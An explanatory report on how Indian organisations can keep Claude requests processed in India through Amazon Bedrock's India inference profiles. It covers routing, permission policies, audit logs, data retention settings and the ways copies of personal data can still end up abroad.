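# In-country processing of Claude requests in India through Amazon Bedrock

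## What did Anthropic announce, and what can Indian customers use now?

Claude is a family of AI models that Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops and sells, mainly to businesses. On 5 October 2026 Anthropic opened a service that lets customers in India have their Claude requests processed on servers inside the country. The service runs on Amazon Bedrock, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It launched with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic aims it at banks, insurers, telecoms companies, government bodies and other organisations that must, or want to, control where their data goes.

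Anthropic's promise covers only the processing of requests made through Amazon Bedrock, which is one of several ways to reach Claude. These limits matter to buyers and are easy to miss in the press coverage.

### One bank query and the terms it needs

Suppose a customer complains to her bank in Mumbai that a card payment went through twice. Her letter gives her name, her account number and the shops where she spent the money. A clerk opens it in the bank's software, which sends the text to Claude with an instruction to summarise the complaint and draft a reply. The draft comes back a few seconds later.

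Engineers call this step inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer a request. Training, the much longer process in which the developer builds the model from large amounts of text, is over before the bank sends anything. Inference happens with every request, and the computer that does it needs the letter in readable form, so a bank's compliance staff care where that computer is.

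Before the model processes the letter, software splits the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Customers pay for each token they send and receive, and developers also state model limits in tokens. Opus 5 can handle a million at once, according to AWS's technical summary of the model, *Claude Opus 5*. The bank could therefore send the customer's entire correspondence along with the letter, so a single request can contain a great deal of personal data.

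AWS owns the computers the bank uses and groups its data centres into Regions, two of which, Mumbai and Hyderabad, are in India. Bedrock is an AWS product that lets customers call AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, with the same account and access controls they use for other AWS services. With each request, the bank's software specifies an inference profile, a setting that determines the model and the Regions allowed to process the request. A global profile allows processing in any supported commercial AWS Region in the world, while an India profile limits it to the Indian Regions.

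Writers covering the launch often use "data residency" and "data localisation" interchangeably. Data residency means keeping data in a chosen country for any reason, such as a bank's promise to its customers, its board's preference or a legal requirement. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. A bank may want data residency even when no localisation rule applies to it, and a supplier can sell data residency without determining what the law requires of the buyer.

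Anthropic sometimes uses "data residency" more narrowly. *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, an Anthropic page for business customers, uses the term only for where prompts, outputs and conversation histories are stored, and uses "inference residency" for where Claude processes a request. The distinction is useful because a server in Hyderabad could do all the processing for the complaint letter while a copy of the letter was stored in a log somewhere else. By Anthropic's definitions, the October launch delivered inference residency, although the company and AWS both advertised it as data residency.

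### Access before October 2026

Indian companies could use Claude well before the launch. *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS guide with sample records from March 2026, describes the usual route. Customers working from the Mumbai and Hyderabad Regions could call Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the older Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, through global profiles. The guide separates the source Region, from which a customer makes the request, from the destination Region, to which Bedrock may send it for processing. For the complaint letter, the source would have been Mumbai, and the destination could have been any commercial AWS Region in the world, which means any Region except the US government ones and those in China. The bank could check a log afterwards to see which Region had processed the letter, but the profile did not restrict processing to India.

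AWS promoted this arrangement as an advantage, and for many customers it was one. AWS says traffic on Indian shopping sites, payment apps and customer-service chatbots rises to three to five times its normal level in peak periods such as Diwali, tax deadlines and cricket tournaments. A worldwide pool of computers can absorb such a surge more easily than two Regions can. A retailer answering questions about delivery times also has little reason to care where its requests are processed.

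AWS's guidance would have steered a bank with a data residency rule away from global profiles. AWS's *Regional availability by models*, which compares routing options, describes global profiles as suited to customers with no data residency constraints and advises customers under residency rules to choose a profile limited to one geography. Claude had no such profile for India. The table in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* has columns for global, US, EU, Japan and Asia-Pacific profiles, but none for India. An Asia-Pacific profile would still have allowed the bank's data to leave the country.

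How much this held Indian companies back is less clear. *The Indianisation of Anthropic*, in the magazine Open, says many sectors could not use Claude effectively because the processing happened abroad. Yet Shinde (2026) reports in *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* that Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's main retail payment systems, were all using Claude by August. These regulated organisations may well have kept Claude away from customers' letters and used it for work such as programming, but the list of names does not show whether they did.

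### From the first plans to the opening

On 7 October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to open an office in Bengaluru in early 2026 (*Expanding our global operations to India with our second Asia Pacific office*, 2025). It said that India was already second only to the United States in consumer use of Claude, and that much of that use was programming. The plans covered local staff, work on Indian languages and partnerships with companies and charities, but not processing requests in India.

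Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that day that its annualised revenue in India had doubled since the October announcement, and that nearly half of Claude use in the country was for computing and mathematical tasks. The company named many partners, from Air India to a legal-aid helpline on WhatsApp, but again made no commitment about where servers would be located.

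Before the announcement, the Economic Times reported that Anthropic was considering Indian data centres for client data and was exploring a partnership with AWS, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic May Store User Data in India as Local Claude Usage Surges*. That report was about storing data in India, whereas Anthropic later announced that it would be processed there.

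Anthropic made the announcement at the start of August 2026; Shinde's report is dated 4 August. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said Claude would have in-country inference in India through Bedrock "in the coming weeks". Irina Ghose, who heads Anthropic's Indian business, called the change a turning point for enterprise AI in the country. She argued that banks, insurers, telecoms companies and public agencies would move from trials to important systems once their data could stay in India. Anthropic also said in the statement that many of the partnerships it wanted with state governments and health programmes involved personal data that could not leave the country.

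Bedrock offered processing within India for OpenAI models almost seven weeks before it did so for Claude. On 18 August, AWS opened India profiles for two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). These profiles send requests only to Regions within India, such as Mumbai and Hyderabad.

Anthropic first let a few customers try the Claude service in an invitation-only private preview. It named two of them: Reliance, a conglomerate with businesses in energy, retail and telecoms, and CRED, an app for credit-card holders. The service became generally available on Monday 5 October, about nine weeks after the August promise of availability in "the coming weeks".

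Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) quoted Anthropic's October statement on the day it was issued. The statement named three models, one each from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, Sonnet is the middle one, and Haiku is the small, fast one for simple tasks in bulk. Opus 5 had been on general sale since 24 July, so customers who needed Indian processing waited a little over ten weeks for it. Haiku 4.5 was a year old; its AWS identifier contains the date 1 October 2025. Anthropic described the available models as "including" these three, so there may be others, but its page for business customers lists the same three as its regional models.

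### What Anthropic promised

In its October statement, Anthropic said, "Requests sent to Claude through the India endpoint are now processed within India." The August wording was almost the same, with "on servers in India" at the end. Anthropic added that deployments through Bedrock come with the audit trails and access controls that risk and compliance teams expect.

Customers have requests processed in India by sending them through what Anthropic calls "the India endpoint" and AWS's technical documents call India profiles. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5*, the technical summary of that model, lists an identifier for India that begins with "in", alongside others for the United States, Europe, Australia and the whole world. The customer's software specifies which one to use. A bank that set up its system with a global identifier in early 2026 and has not changed it still gets worldwide processing.

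Using the Mumbai Region does not change this. The sample program that AWS published for Indian customers before the launch sets the Region to Mumbai but uses the global profile, so a developer who copied it would be sending letters from an Indian Region to computers that might be anywhere. The October announcement does not switch such requests to processing in India, and the two set-ups look identical to the clerk.

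The larger gap is storage, because Anthropic's sentence covers where servers process a request but not every copy of the letter or the reply that may exist before and after. Several people with an interest in the launch talked as if it covered storage too. Ghose spoke in August of data that "can stay in India". Mohit Kapoor, chief technology officer of the Mahindra Group, an industrial conglomerate, said in October that the service would keep the group's data as well as its AI workloads within Indian borders. A company can keep its data in India, but it has to make separate choices about storage.

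Anthropic's marketing also goes further than its launch statement. According to its page for business customers, regional endpoints guarantee that both storage and processing stay in the chosen geography, and India is on the page's list of places with regional service. But the page describes service in many countries and on three companies' clouds in general terms. Indian buyers would do better to rely on the narrower wording of the October launch statement, and to check AWS's settings and contracts for anything it doesn't cover.

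Press summaries overstated the promise in another way. Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026), an edited version of a report by the Press Trust of India news agency, said all processing would take place within India's "jurisdiction". The sentence from Anthropic that Business Standard quoted is about location. Servers in Hyderabad are subject to Indian law, but American law may also apply to their owner, an American company. Anthropic offered "data residency assurances", which a bank can show its auditors or regulator, but it did not say that using the service makes a bank compliant with any Indian rule.

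Ghose called the launch a long-term commitment, by which she meant a growing team in India and more local partnerships. She gave no timetable for bringing later models to Indian servers, which matters because a leading model can be overtaken within months.

### Which Claude products the promise covers

The October launch applies to Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic also sells Claude directly, through apps and a programming interface, and other cloud companies resell it. Each of these routes has its own rules on location.

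Most individual users know Claude through its apps: the website, the desktop program and Claude Code, a tool for programmers. None of them has a setting to keep processing in India. Companies on usage-billed Enterprise plans can restrict processing to the United States, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*. With that setting off, Anthropic may route requests to servers in other regions for speed and availability. If the clerk in Mumbai pastes the complaint letter into the Claude website instead of the bank's software, the October promise does not apply to it.

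Developers who use Anthropic's API directly have a similar choice. They can mark each request "us" or "global", the only two values listed in Anthropic's *Data residency*. Stored data can be kept only in the United States. A bank that wants its requests processed in India therefore has to buy Claude from AWS, even if it already has a contract with Anthropic.

A customer that wants in-country processing also has to buy the right product from AWS, because there are two with similar names. Claude Platform on AWS lets customers pay through AWS and sign in with their AWS identities, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's infrastructure boundary, as InfoQ (2026) reported in May. It offers only global and American processing. With Bedrock, AWS is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. A purchasing department could easily confuse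 the two because AWS sends the invoice for both.

Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their clouds, but neither was part of the October announcement. Anthropic's page for business customers lists regional service in Asia-Pacific as included on Google's cloud and not included on Microsoft's. Asia-Pacific service is not enough for an Indian bank, because the server could be in Tokyo or Singapore. Google also sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, and the Anthropic-managed version has the same "us" or "global" choice as Anthropic's own interface. A bank that prefers Google would have to check separately which models, if any, run in Google's Indian data centres.

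### Additions since October

The largest change came on 2 December 2026, when Amazon announced two services in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). One lets customers run Claude inside their own data centres, on AWS-supplied equipment called AI Factories. For a bank with a data centre in Navi Mumbai, this would be a stricter form of in-country inference than the India endpoint, since requests need not leave the bank's premises for processing. It would also take far more work than changing an identifier in a line of code, and only the largest institutions are likely to consider it.

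The other service is Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock. An agent is a program in which the model carries out a task over many steps, such as looking up the disputed payment, checking it against the bank's refund policy and drafting the reply. In May, Anthropic's ready-made system for running agents was a feature of Claude Platform on AWS, so it was outside AWS's boundary. With the December release, customers can build agents that stay in their AWS environment. AWS has Regions on several continents, however, so an Indian bank would still need to check in which country the agent runs and keeps its files between steps.

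Anthropic's API documentation now refers to Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which are newer than the Opus and Haiku models in the October launch. Its page for business customers still lists Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 for regional use, so a bank planning to use the India endpoint should plan on those three models.

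## How does Amazon Bedrock keep a request inside India?

When a request specifies the India profile, Bedrock runs the model only in Mumbai or Hyderabad. The same software could specify the global profile in its next request, so a bank that needs processing to stay in India also has to set rules that reject requests using other profiles. Its auditors can check in AWS's activity log where each request ran.

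AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* gives the fullest account of Indian routing, but it covers OpenAI's models. For Claude, AWS's technical summaries of each model and its general security guidance confirm the profile names and the two Regions for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A few details, including how Bedrock chooses between Mumbai and Hyderabad, appear only in the OpenAI account. They probably apply to Claude too, because Bedrock uses the same profile system for both companies' models.

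### The three routing choices

| Routing choice | Where Bedrock may run the model | Capacity | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Region | Only the Region the customer calls | One Region | Not offered |
| India profile | Mumbai or Hyderabad | Two Regions | Offered |
| Global profile | Any supported commercial AWS Region | All those Regions | Offered |

AWS's security guide *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* recommends that customers who need all processing in one Region call the model there directly. They then know exactly where their data goes, but they are limited to that Region's computing capacity. Indian customers cannot do this within India for the two larger models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. AWS offers single-Region processing for both models in Seoul, and for Sonnet 5 in Singapore and London as well, but for neither in Mumbai or Hyderabad. A bank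 whose board has approved only Mumbai would have to extend that approval to Hyderabad before using the India profile.

The India profile is a geographic profile, the middle option. It adds a second Region's computers, so Bedrock can move work from a crowded Region to a quieter one. The pool is still small by AWS's standards. The equivalent profiles for Opus 5 give a customer in Virginia three Regions and a customer in Frankfurt six, although Regions differ in size, so their number is only a rough guide to capacity. AWS sells dedicated capacity or faster service for some models, but it offers neither for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Indian payments company therefore shares the two Regions with other customers even at busy times such as Diwali, and cannot pay for priority.

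Both Regions in the India profile are in India. Some other geographic profiles cross national borders. For example, a Canadian customer who uses the US profile for Opus 5 may have a request processed in Canada or in any of three US Regions.

The global profile has the largest pool of Regions, which AWS can expand over time, and doesn't guarantee which country will process a request. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* says that the list of Regions in a geographic profile never changes. To include a new Region, AWS may create a new profile, and customers decide whether to switch. That rule predates the India launch, and AWS now tells customers to ask Bedrock for the current list, which a careful bank would do periodically.

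### Profile names for Claude

The India profiles for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are `in.anthropic.claude-opus-5` and `in.anthropic.claude-sonnet-5`. Both profiles use the two Indian Regions, Mumbai and Hyderabad, and a request from either Region may run in the same Region or the other one.

The India profile name for Haiku 4.5 is less certain. Anthropic included the model in the launch statement that Business Standard quoted, but AWS's summaries of the other two models do not cover it. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* gives the base name as `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` and explains that developers add a prefix to form a profile name. The India profile should therefore be `in.anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0`, probably with the same two Regions, but this is a deduction because Anthropic's table of prefixes still has no column for India. A developer can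 check it by sending Bedrock a GetInferenceProfile request from Mumbai, which returns the profile's Regions.

AWS warns in its summaries of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 that at least one profile for each model belongs to a group with "limited model selection", for which it expects to offer fewer models and may not release new ones. It does not say which profile. In August, before the India profile existed, AWS's summary of Opus 5 listed the US, European and Australian profiles without this warning. The India profile is therefore the most likely candidate, though AWS may have introduced the category since then.

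The warning matters because AWS eventually retires models on Bedrock. It has promised to keep Sonnet 5 until at least 30 June 2027 and Opus 5 until at least 24 July 2027. A bank that builds its complaints system on the India profile should ask AWS now which models will replace them on that profile.

### The complaint letter's journey

Suppose the Mumbai bank has set everything up correctly. When the clerk opens the letter about the double card payment, the bank's software, which runs in AWS's Mumbai Region, prepares a request containing the letter, the instruction to summarise it and the profile name `in.anthropic.claude-sonnet-5`.

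The software sends this request to Bedrock's ordinary address in Mumbai, which also receives global requests from Mumbai. Press reports such as Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* use the phrase "India endpoint", which can suggest a separate address. If a developer forgets the prefix and sends only the model name, Bedrock returns an error rather than sending the request abroad.

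Bedrock next checks the software's identity and permissions. The software identifies itself with the bank's AWS credentials or a short-lived key. It must have permission to use the India profile and to use Sonnet 5 in both Mumbai and Hyderabad. If any of these permissions is missing, the request fails.

If the permissions allow the request, Bedrock chooses a Region to process it. AWS says this choice is based on capacity for OpenAI's models. In its guidance with Claude examples, AWS says only that Bedrock selects the "optimal" Region, so the role of capacity for Claude is an inference. If capacity does decide the choice, Bedrock would send a request to Hyderabad when Mumbai is busy and Hyderabad has room.

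The letter travels encrypted over AWS's own network, so anyone who tapped the line between the two cities would get unreadable data. The encryption protects the letter only in transit, because the model needs readable text. In Hyderabad, AWS's computers run Sonnet 5, which produces the summary and the draft reply. Bedrock encrypts the answer and returns it to the bank's software in Mumbai. The clerk sees the draft on screen, with no sign that another city was involved.

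Bedrock can process a request in Hyderabad even if the bank has never enabled that Region. AWS requires customers to enable some Regions before using them directly, but this doesn't apply to requests it routes through a profile. The bank's compliance staff may know only of a Mumbai account and be surprised to find Hyderabad in the logs. At least for OpenAI's models, AWS bills the request and counts it against the bank's usage limits in Mumbai, whichever Region processes it.

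When both Regions are full, Bedrock has nowhere else to send the letter, so the request would have to wait or fail. A programmer under pressure to keep the complaints desk running might add code that retries with the global profile. That code would send letters abroad only at busy times, when staff are least likely to notice. The bank can prevent this only with a central block.

### Permissions for the India profile

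A program cannot use Bedrock until an administrator grants it access. For a geographic profile, the administrator must grant access to the profile itself, the model in the source Region and the model in every destination Region. For the bank, this means access to the India profile for Sonnet 5 as called from Mumbai, and to Sonnet 5 itself in both Mumbai and Hyderabad.

AWS has published sample policies for OpenAI's models in India and for Claude in the United States. They have the same structure, so a policy for Claude in India should need only the Indian profile and Regions from the first and Claude's model names in the right form. Both samples include a condition that lets the program use the model only when the request comes through the named profile. With this condition, the bank's permission to use Sonnet 5 in Mumbai cannot help authorise a request through another profile.

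Permission to use the profile applies to one source Region. If the bank keeps a standby copy of its software in Hyderabad, it also has to grant permission to call the profile from Hyderabad. Otherwise the standby system won't be able to reach Claude when it starts up during an outage in Mumbai.

### Why a ban on Hyderabad stops requests from Mumbai

A large bank has many AWS accounts and many administrators who can grant permissions. AWS therefore lets an organisation set service control policies, rules that apply across its accounts. A ban in such a policy holds even if an administrator in one department later grants the banned permission.

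Many organisations use these policies to ban Regions they do not need. If the bank already has a policy that allows only Mumbai, every request through the India profile will fail, even if its administrators set up the profile and grant every permission correctly, and even when Mumbai has spare capacity.

The requests fail because the bank's policy has to allow every Region on the profile's list, including those Bedrock would not have used for that request. AWS says that requests through OpenAI's India profiles fail if an organisation blocks either destination, even though the source Region is still accessible. Its general guide applies the same rule to all cross-Region profiles, so it should hold for Claude in India. In a United States example from the security guide, the profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, so a company that allows only Virginia cannot use it.

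AWS does not explain why it chose this design, but the design makes a failure easier to diagnose because the request fails every time. If Bedrock checked only the Region it had picked, the clerk's requests would succeed whenever Mumbai had capacity and fail whenever Bedrock picked Hyderabad. The bank's engineers would see failures come and go with other customers' traffic.

The bank therefore cannot restrict the India profile to Mumbai by banning Hyderabad. It has to allow Hyderabad, but it can do so for Bedrock alone. One of AWS's sample policies exempts Bedrock from the general ban on Regions and gives it a separate list of allowed ones. If the bank puts Mumbai and Hyderabad on that list, its databases and other systems remain barred from Hyderabad. Banks that use AWS Control Tower should make the change with the tools AWS provides, because AWS strongly discourages editing Control Tower's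 policies by hand.

### How to block global profiles

The bank should not rely on its programmers to choose the right profile, because all three sample programs in AWS's summary of Opus 5 use the global one, as did the older sample for Indian customers.

AWS provides a policy that blocks global profiles throughout an organisation. It rejects requests that name a profile beginning with "global" and have the Region value "unspecified", which Bedrock uses for global requests. A list of allowed Regions for Bedrock also blocks them, as long as "unspecified" is not on it. A bank that allows Bedrock only in Mumbai and Hyderabad therefore already blocks the global profile. An explicit ban is still a worthwhile second safeguard, in case someone later adds "unspecified" to the list to fix an error.

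AWS also has a sample policy for American customers that rejects every profile except those beginning with "us". An Indian bank could presumably replace "us" with "in" to exclude the global profile and all foreign geographic profiles with one rule. This rule applies only to requests that use a profile, so it would not stop an employee from calling Opus 5 directly in Seoul. The list of allowed Regions blocks those direct calls.

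Bedrock has two technical interfaces, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. The India profiles work only on bedrock-runtime, which AWS recommends for new software. For bedrock-mantle, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists only global routing in Mumbai and Hyderabad, while AWS's summaries of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do not list India. According to either source, a bank cannot get India-only processing through bedrock-mantle.

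The bank's rules could miss such requests. AWS's sample bans cover permissions that begin with `bedrock:`, but Anthropic lists the other interface's permission as `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, so the bank should not expect a ban on the first to cover the second. It should ban the bedrock-mantle permission separately, then test that a request through that interface fails.

### What an auditor can learn from the log

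AWS records Bedrock requests in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account. For a request that uses a cross-Region profile, the entry's `inferenceRegion` field gives the Region that ran the model. AWS keeps these entries in the source Region, so the bank's auditor can find them all in Mumbai, including those for letters that went to Hyderabad. For OpenAI's India profiles, AWS says the field always contains `ap-south-1`, the code for Mumbai, or `ap-south-2`, the code for Hyderabad. The same should be true for Claude, because its India profiles have the same two destinations.

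The auditor also needs to check `awsRegion` and `modelId`. The `awsRegion` field gives the source Region, not the place of processing, so it shows Mumbai on every line, even for letters that went to Tokyo. The `modelId` field shows the profile the software specified.

A sample entry for Claude in AWS's security guide shows why the profile matters. Dated 2 October 2025, it records a request sent from Sydney through the global profile for Sonnet 4.5. Bedrock processed it in Melbourne. The request stayed in Australia, but the profile would have allowed Bedrock to send it to another continent. The same thing can happen in India, as these invented entries for the bank illustrate:

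| `awsRegion` | Profile in `modelId` | `inferenceRegion` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | India | Hyderabad | Bedrock could use only Indian Regions |
| Mumbai | Global | Mumbai | The letter stayed in India by chance |
| Mumbai | Global | Tokyo | The letter left India |

The second entry is the most likely to mislead, because the bank's system could send requests outside India on a busy day even if it keeps them there on a quiet one. An auditor who checks a hundred letters from a quiet day might find an Indian Region in every `inferenceRegion` field and wrongly conclude that the system always keeps requests in India. The third entry clearly shows the problem, but only after the system has sent the letter.

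If every entry has both the India profile and an Indian `inferenceRegion`, the bank has good evidence that AWS processed those requests in India. However, this evidence comes from AWS, and the bank cannot independently check which computer ran the model. It has to rely on its contract with AWS and any outside audits of AWS for assurance that the field is accurate.

To further check that the log is complete, the bank's software can count the requests it sends, and the auditor can compare that number with the entries in CloudTrail. AWS also publishes a count of requests for each profile, and a shortfall in the India profile's count would suggest that some requests took another route. None of these counts would reveal a letter that a clerk had pasted into the Claude website.

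The `inferenceRegion` field records only where the model ran. It does not show where copies of the letter remain, whether in the bank's own logs or among content that AWS's abuse checks have flagged. A log with no global requests also does not prove that the bank's block on global profiles works, because people at the bank may not have tried one. To test the block, the auditor can ask an engineer to send a harmless request through the global profile and confirm that it fails.

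## Which data can still be stored or sent elsewhere?

For the Claude models in the India launch, Bedrock appears to keep no requests or answers once the model has finished, and AWS says Anthropic cannot read them. Customers make most of the copies that remain, in logs, backups and test files. Even when Claude runs only in Mumbai or Hyderabad, these copies can end up abroad, as can text that passes through a content filter, a search tool or a supplier's software.

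Suppose a man in Pune sends his health insurer a scanned hospital report about a knee operation, which also mentions his diabetes and an old episode of depression. The insurer's claims program, which runs in AWS's Mumbai Region, sends the report to Opus 5 through the India profile to check whether the policy covers the operation. A claims handler receives a summary and a suggested decision. The insurer's compliance officer then has to work out where every copy of the report is, who can open it and when it will be deleted.

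### What Bedrock keeps

Customers control retention on Bedrock by choosing a mode, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. Under `none`, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. Under `default`, the model's own policy applies, and for some models AWS keeps data to look for abuse. Under `aws_review`, the customer also lets AWS staff read the data it keeps if the model's developer requires such a review. New accounts start on `inherit`, which leaves the choice unset, so the model's policy applies there too.

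A permissive mode does not by itself cause AWS to keep anything. If a model permits `none`, Bedrock stores nothing from it, whatever the customer has chosen. The evidence differs for each of the three models in India:

| Model | Does AWS keep prompts and answers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | No, by default | AWS's launch notice for the model |
| Haiku 4.5 | No, by default | AWS's general rule for Bedrock, unchanged for Claude models older than Fable 5 |
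| Sonnet 5 | Probably not | Absent from AWS's list of models that need human review |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (not in the India launch) | Yes, for up to 30 days | AWS's retention rules |

AWS (2026) announced Opus 5 with zero data retention "enabled by default" on Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, customers have to ask for zero data retention.

The evidence for Sonnet 5 is weaker. On AWS's question-and-answer site, a community expert answered a customer's question about the model's European profile, *Does the EU Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 inference profile send prompts*, by saying that Sonnet 5 does not require sharing data with Anthropic. AWS itself could still keep some content. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which also have India profiles, it keeps whatever its automatic abuse checks flag. The insurer can find out whether Sonnet 5 needs retention by setting the mode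 to `none` and sending a harmless request. Bedrock will return an error if it does.

The insurer should leave the mode on `none` afterwards, because the same error would then stop a developer from switching the assistant to a Fable model. The setting applies to one account in one Region, and AWS does not specify which Region's setting governs a request that starts in Mumbai and runs in Hyderabad, so it is safest to set the mode in both. AWS also offers a policy that stops people changing the mode across an organisation, but according to AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, the policy does not set the mode itself. Someone has to set it in every account, or the policy will lock new accounts on `inherit`.

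### Who can read flagged content

AWS runs automatic checks on Bedrock traffic to catch misuse. A hospital report on an overdose or an assault could plausibly be flagged by mistake, so it matters what happens to flagged text.

The rules on storing and sharing data changed twice in 2026. When AWS added Fable 5 to Bedrock in June, customers had to choose a mode called `provider_data_share` to use the model. AWS said this mode let Bedrock keep their data and share it with the model's developer. Anthropic required the data to be kept for 30 days, with human review of flagged content. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, complained that a single account-wide command could share a company's prompts with Anthropic, and that AWS had given no warning. InfoQ (2026) reported his broader objection that companies had valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between them and model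 developers. Regulated firms that opted in also had to add Anthropic to their lists of companies with access to their data.

AWS has since reversed this. At the start of September, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that AWS had deleted its language about transferring content to Anthropic. AWS now reviews content from Fable models itself and says that content stays within AWS. The old mode still exists, but it no longer causes content to be shared.

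For Fable models, AWS holds the retained copy in the Region that processed the request. With an India profile, that would be Mumbai or Hyderabad. With a global profile, a medical report could be stored for up to 30 days in whichever country had spare capacity. Some large customers can get an exemption from retention through the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme. An insurer that wants to use Fable should ask about it before sending any real claims.

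Anthropic can't see the prompts, the answers or Bedrock's logs because it has no login to the account where its software runs. In each Region, AWS's Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model developer. Anthropic delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into that account and runs it there. AWS re:Post's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that AWS doesn't use the data to train models. This is a strong protection for an insurer worried that a claimant's diagnosis might turn up in a future version of Claude, although it depends on AWS describing its own system accurately.

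It is less clear whether AWS's own staff can see the data. AWS says it reviews content only for models whose developer requires human review, which excludes the three in India. But ConductAtlas recorded a June change to AWS's general service terms that allows AWS to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days for abuse checks, and to review suspected child sexual abuse material before reporting it to the authorities. Those terms cover many services and models, so they may permit more than Bedrock does with Opus 5. Because a contract normally takes precedence over a help page, the insurer's lawyers should still ask AWS to confirm in writing that zero retention has no exception for flagged content.

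### The insurer's own logs

Bedrock can record the full text of every request and answer for the customer. This feature, called model invocation logging, is off by default. Many regulated companies will want it on. An insurer that rejects a claim, for example, may later have to explain what the assistant told the handler. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs so that they can investigate misuse. If an insurer follows this advice and also chooses zero retention, its own account will hold a complete copy of the report even though AWS retains none.

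According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, customers can send model invocation logs only to storage in the same account and Region. That storage can be S3, which holds files, or CloudWatch Logs, which holds searchable log entries. The claims assistant calls Bedrock from Mumbai, so its log stays in Mumbai even when a request runs in Hyderabad.

CloudWatch Logs keeps entries forever unless the customer sets a limit. Barking Iguana's *Pop Quiz*, a training blog written partly with a language model, points out that the log can therefore outlast every other copy of the data. It also warns that AWS's ready-made compliance check accepts "Never expire" as a limit, so a company that relies on the check may not notice that its logs are never deleted.

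A scanned report is stored separately from its log entry, so it needs its own deletion rule. Each log entry holds up to 100 KB of text. Bedrock puts anything larger, along with images and other binary data, into S3 as separate files and leaves only a reference in the entry. If the insurer sets CloudWatch to delete entries after 30 days but sets no deletion rule for the S3 bucket, the twelve-page scan will remain after the entry is deleted.

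Developers can accidentally add personal data to the log. Bedrock lets them attach labels to each request, usually to track costs by team. A developer who uses the claimant's name or policy number as a label creates a record that is much easier to search than a scan.

The log covers calls through bedrock-runtime but not through bedrock-mantle. Because bedrock-mantle has no India profiles, the requests most likely to leave India are among those the log doesn't record.

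CloudTrail, the activity log an auditor uses to check where the model ran, is much less sensitive because it records who called which model and when, without the text of the report. A leak could still reveal that a particular handler was working at midnight, but it would not expose the claimant's diagnosis.

### Caches, backups and files for testing

Caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text. If the claims assistant sends forty pages of policy wording with every report, Bedrock can briefly store the processed wording instead of processing it again each time. Anthropic's guide for Haiku 4.5 and older models says that automatic caching is unavailable on Bedrock, so developers have to mark what they want cached. If they put the marker after the policy wording and before the medical report, the report stays out of the cache. AWS says caching for OpenAI's models stays within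 the India profile's boundary, and the same is presumably true for Claude.

The insurer's own plan determines where its backups are stored, and Bedrock does not control this. A company that set up disaster recovery when AWS had only one Indian Region may still copy its files to Singapore every night. Those files would include the original report, Claude's summary of it and the part of the request log stored in S3. Hyderabad can now serve as the second site, but the company would have to change its backup plan to use it.

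Files for testing and support are the hardest to track because people make them by hand. An engineer who wants to know whether Sonnet 5 reads scans as well as Opus 5 might download two hundred real reports to a laptop, or to a bucket in Virginia left over from an earlier project. Another might attach the knee report to a support ticket because the assistant keeps misreading it, and the person who opens the ticket could be in any country. Invented reports would be enough for most tests. For tests that need real reports, the insurer can restrict testing to a bucket in India that is set to delete its contents after a few weeks.

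Programmers may also paste a report into Claude Code while debugging. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, it follows the customer's cloud retention settings, and any retained data stays with the cloud provider. Neither those settings nor the India profile applies if the programmer has signed in with an Anthropic account instead.

### How a report can leave while Claude stays in India

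The simplest way for data to leave India is through the global profile, which Anthropic's guide for Haiku 4.5 and older models still marks as recommended. The rules that block global profiles prevent this, but they may not prevent the following cases, in which the insurer could use the India profile correctly for every request and still send the report abroad.

AWS sells an optional filter called Guardrails that checks prompts and answers for harmful content and attempts to trick the model. Its routing is separate from Claude's. To use the newer Standard tier, customers have to opt in to processing across several Regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). The older Classic tier doesn't require this, but AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests it for applications that mainly use English, French or Spanish,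 so an insurer that receives claims in Hindi and Marathi has a good reason to pick Standard.

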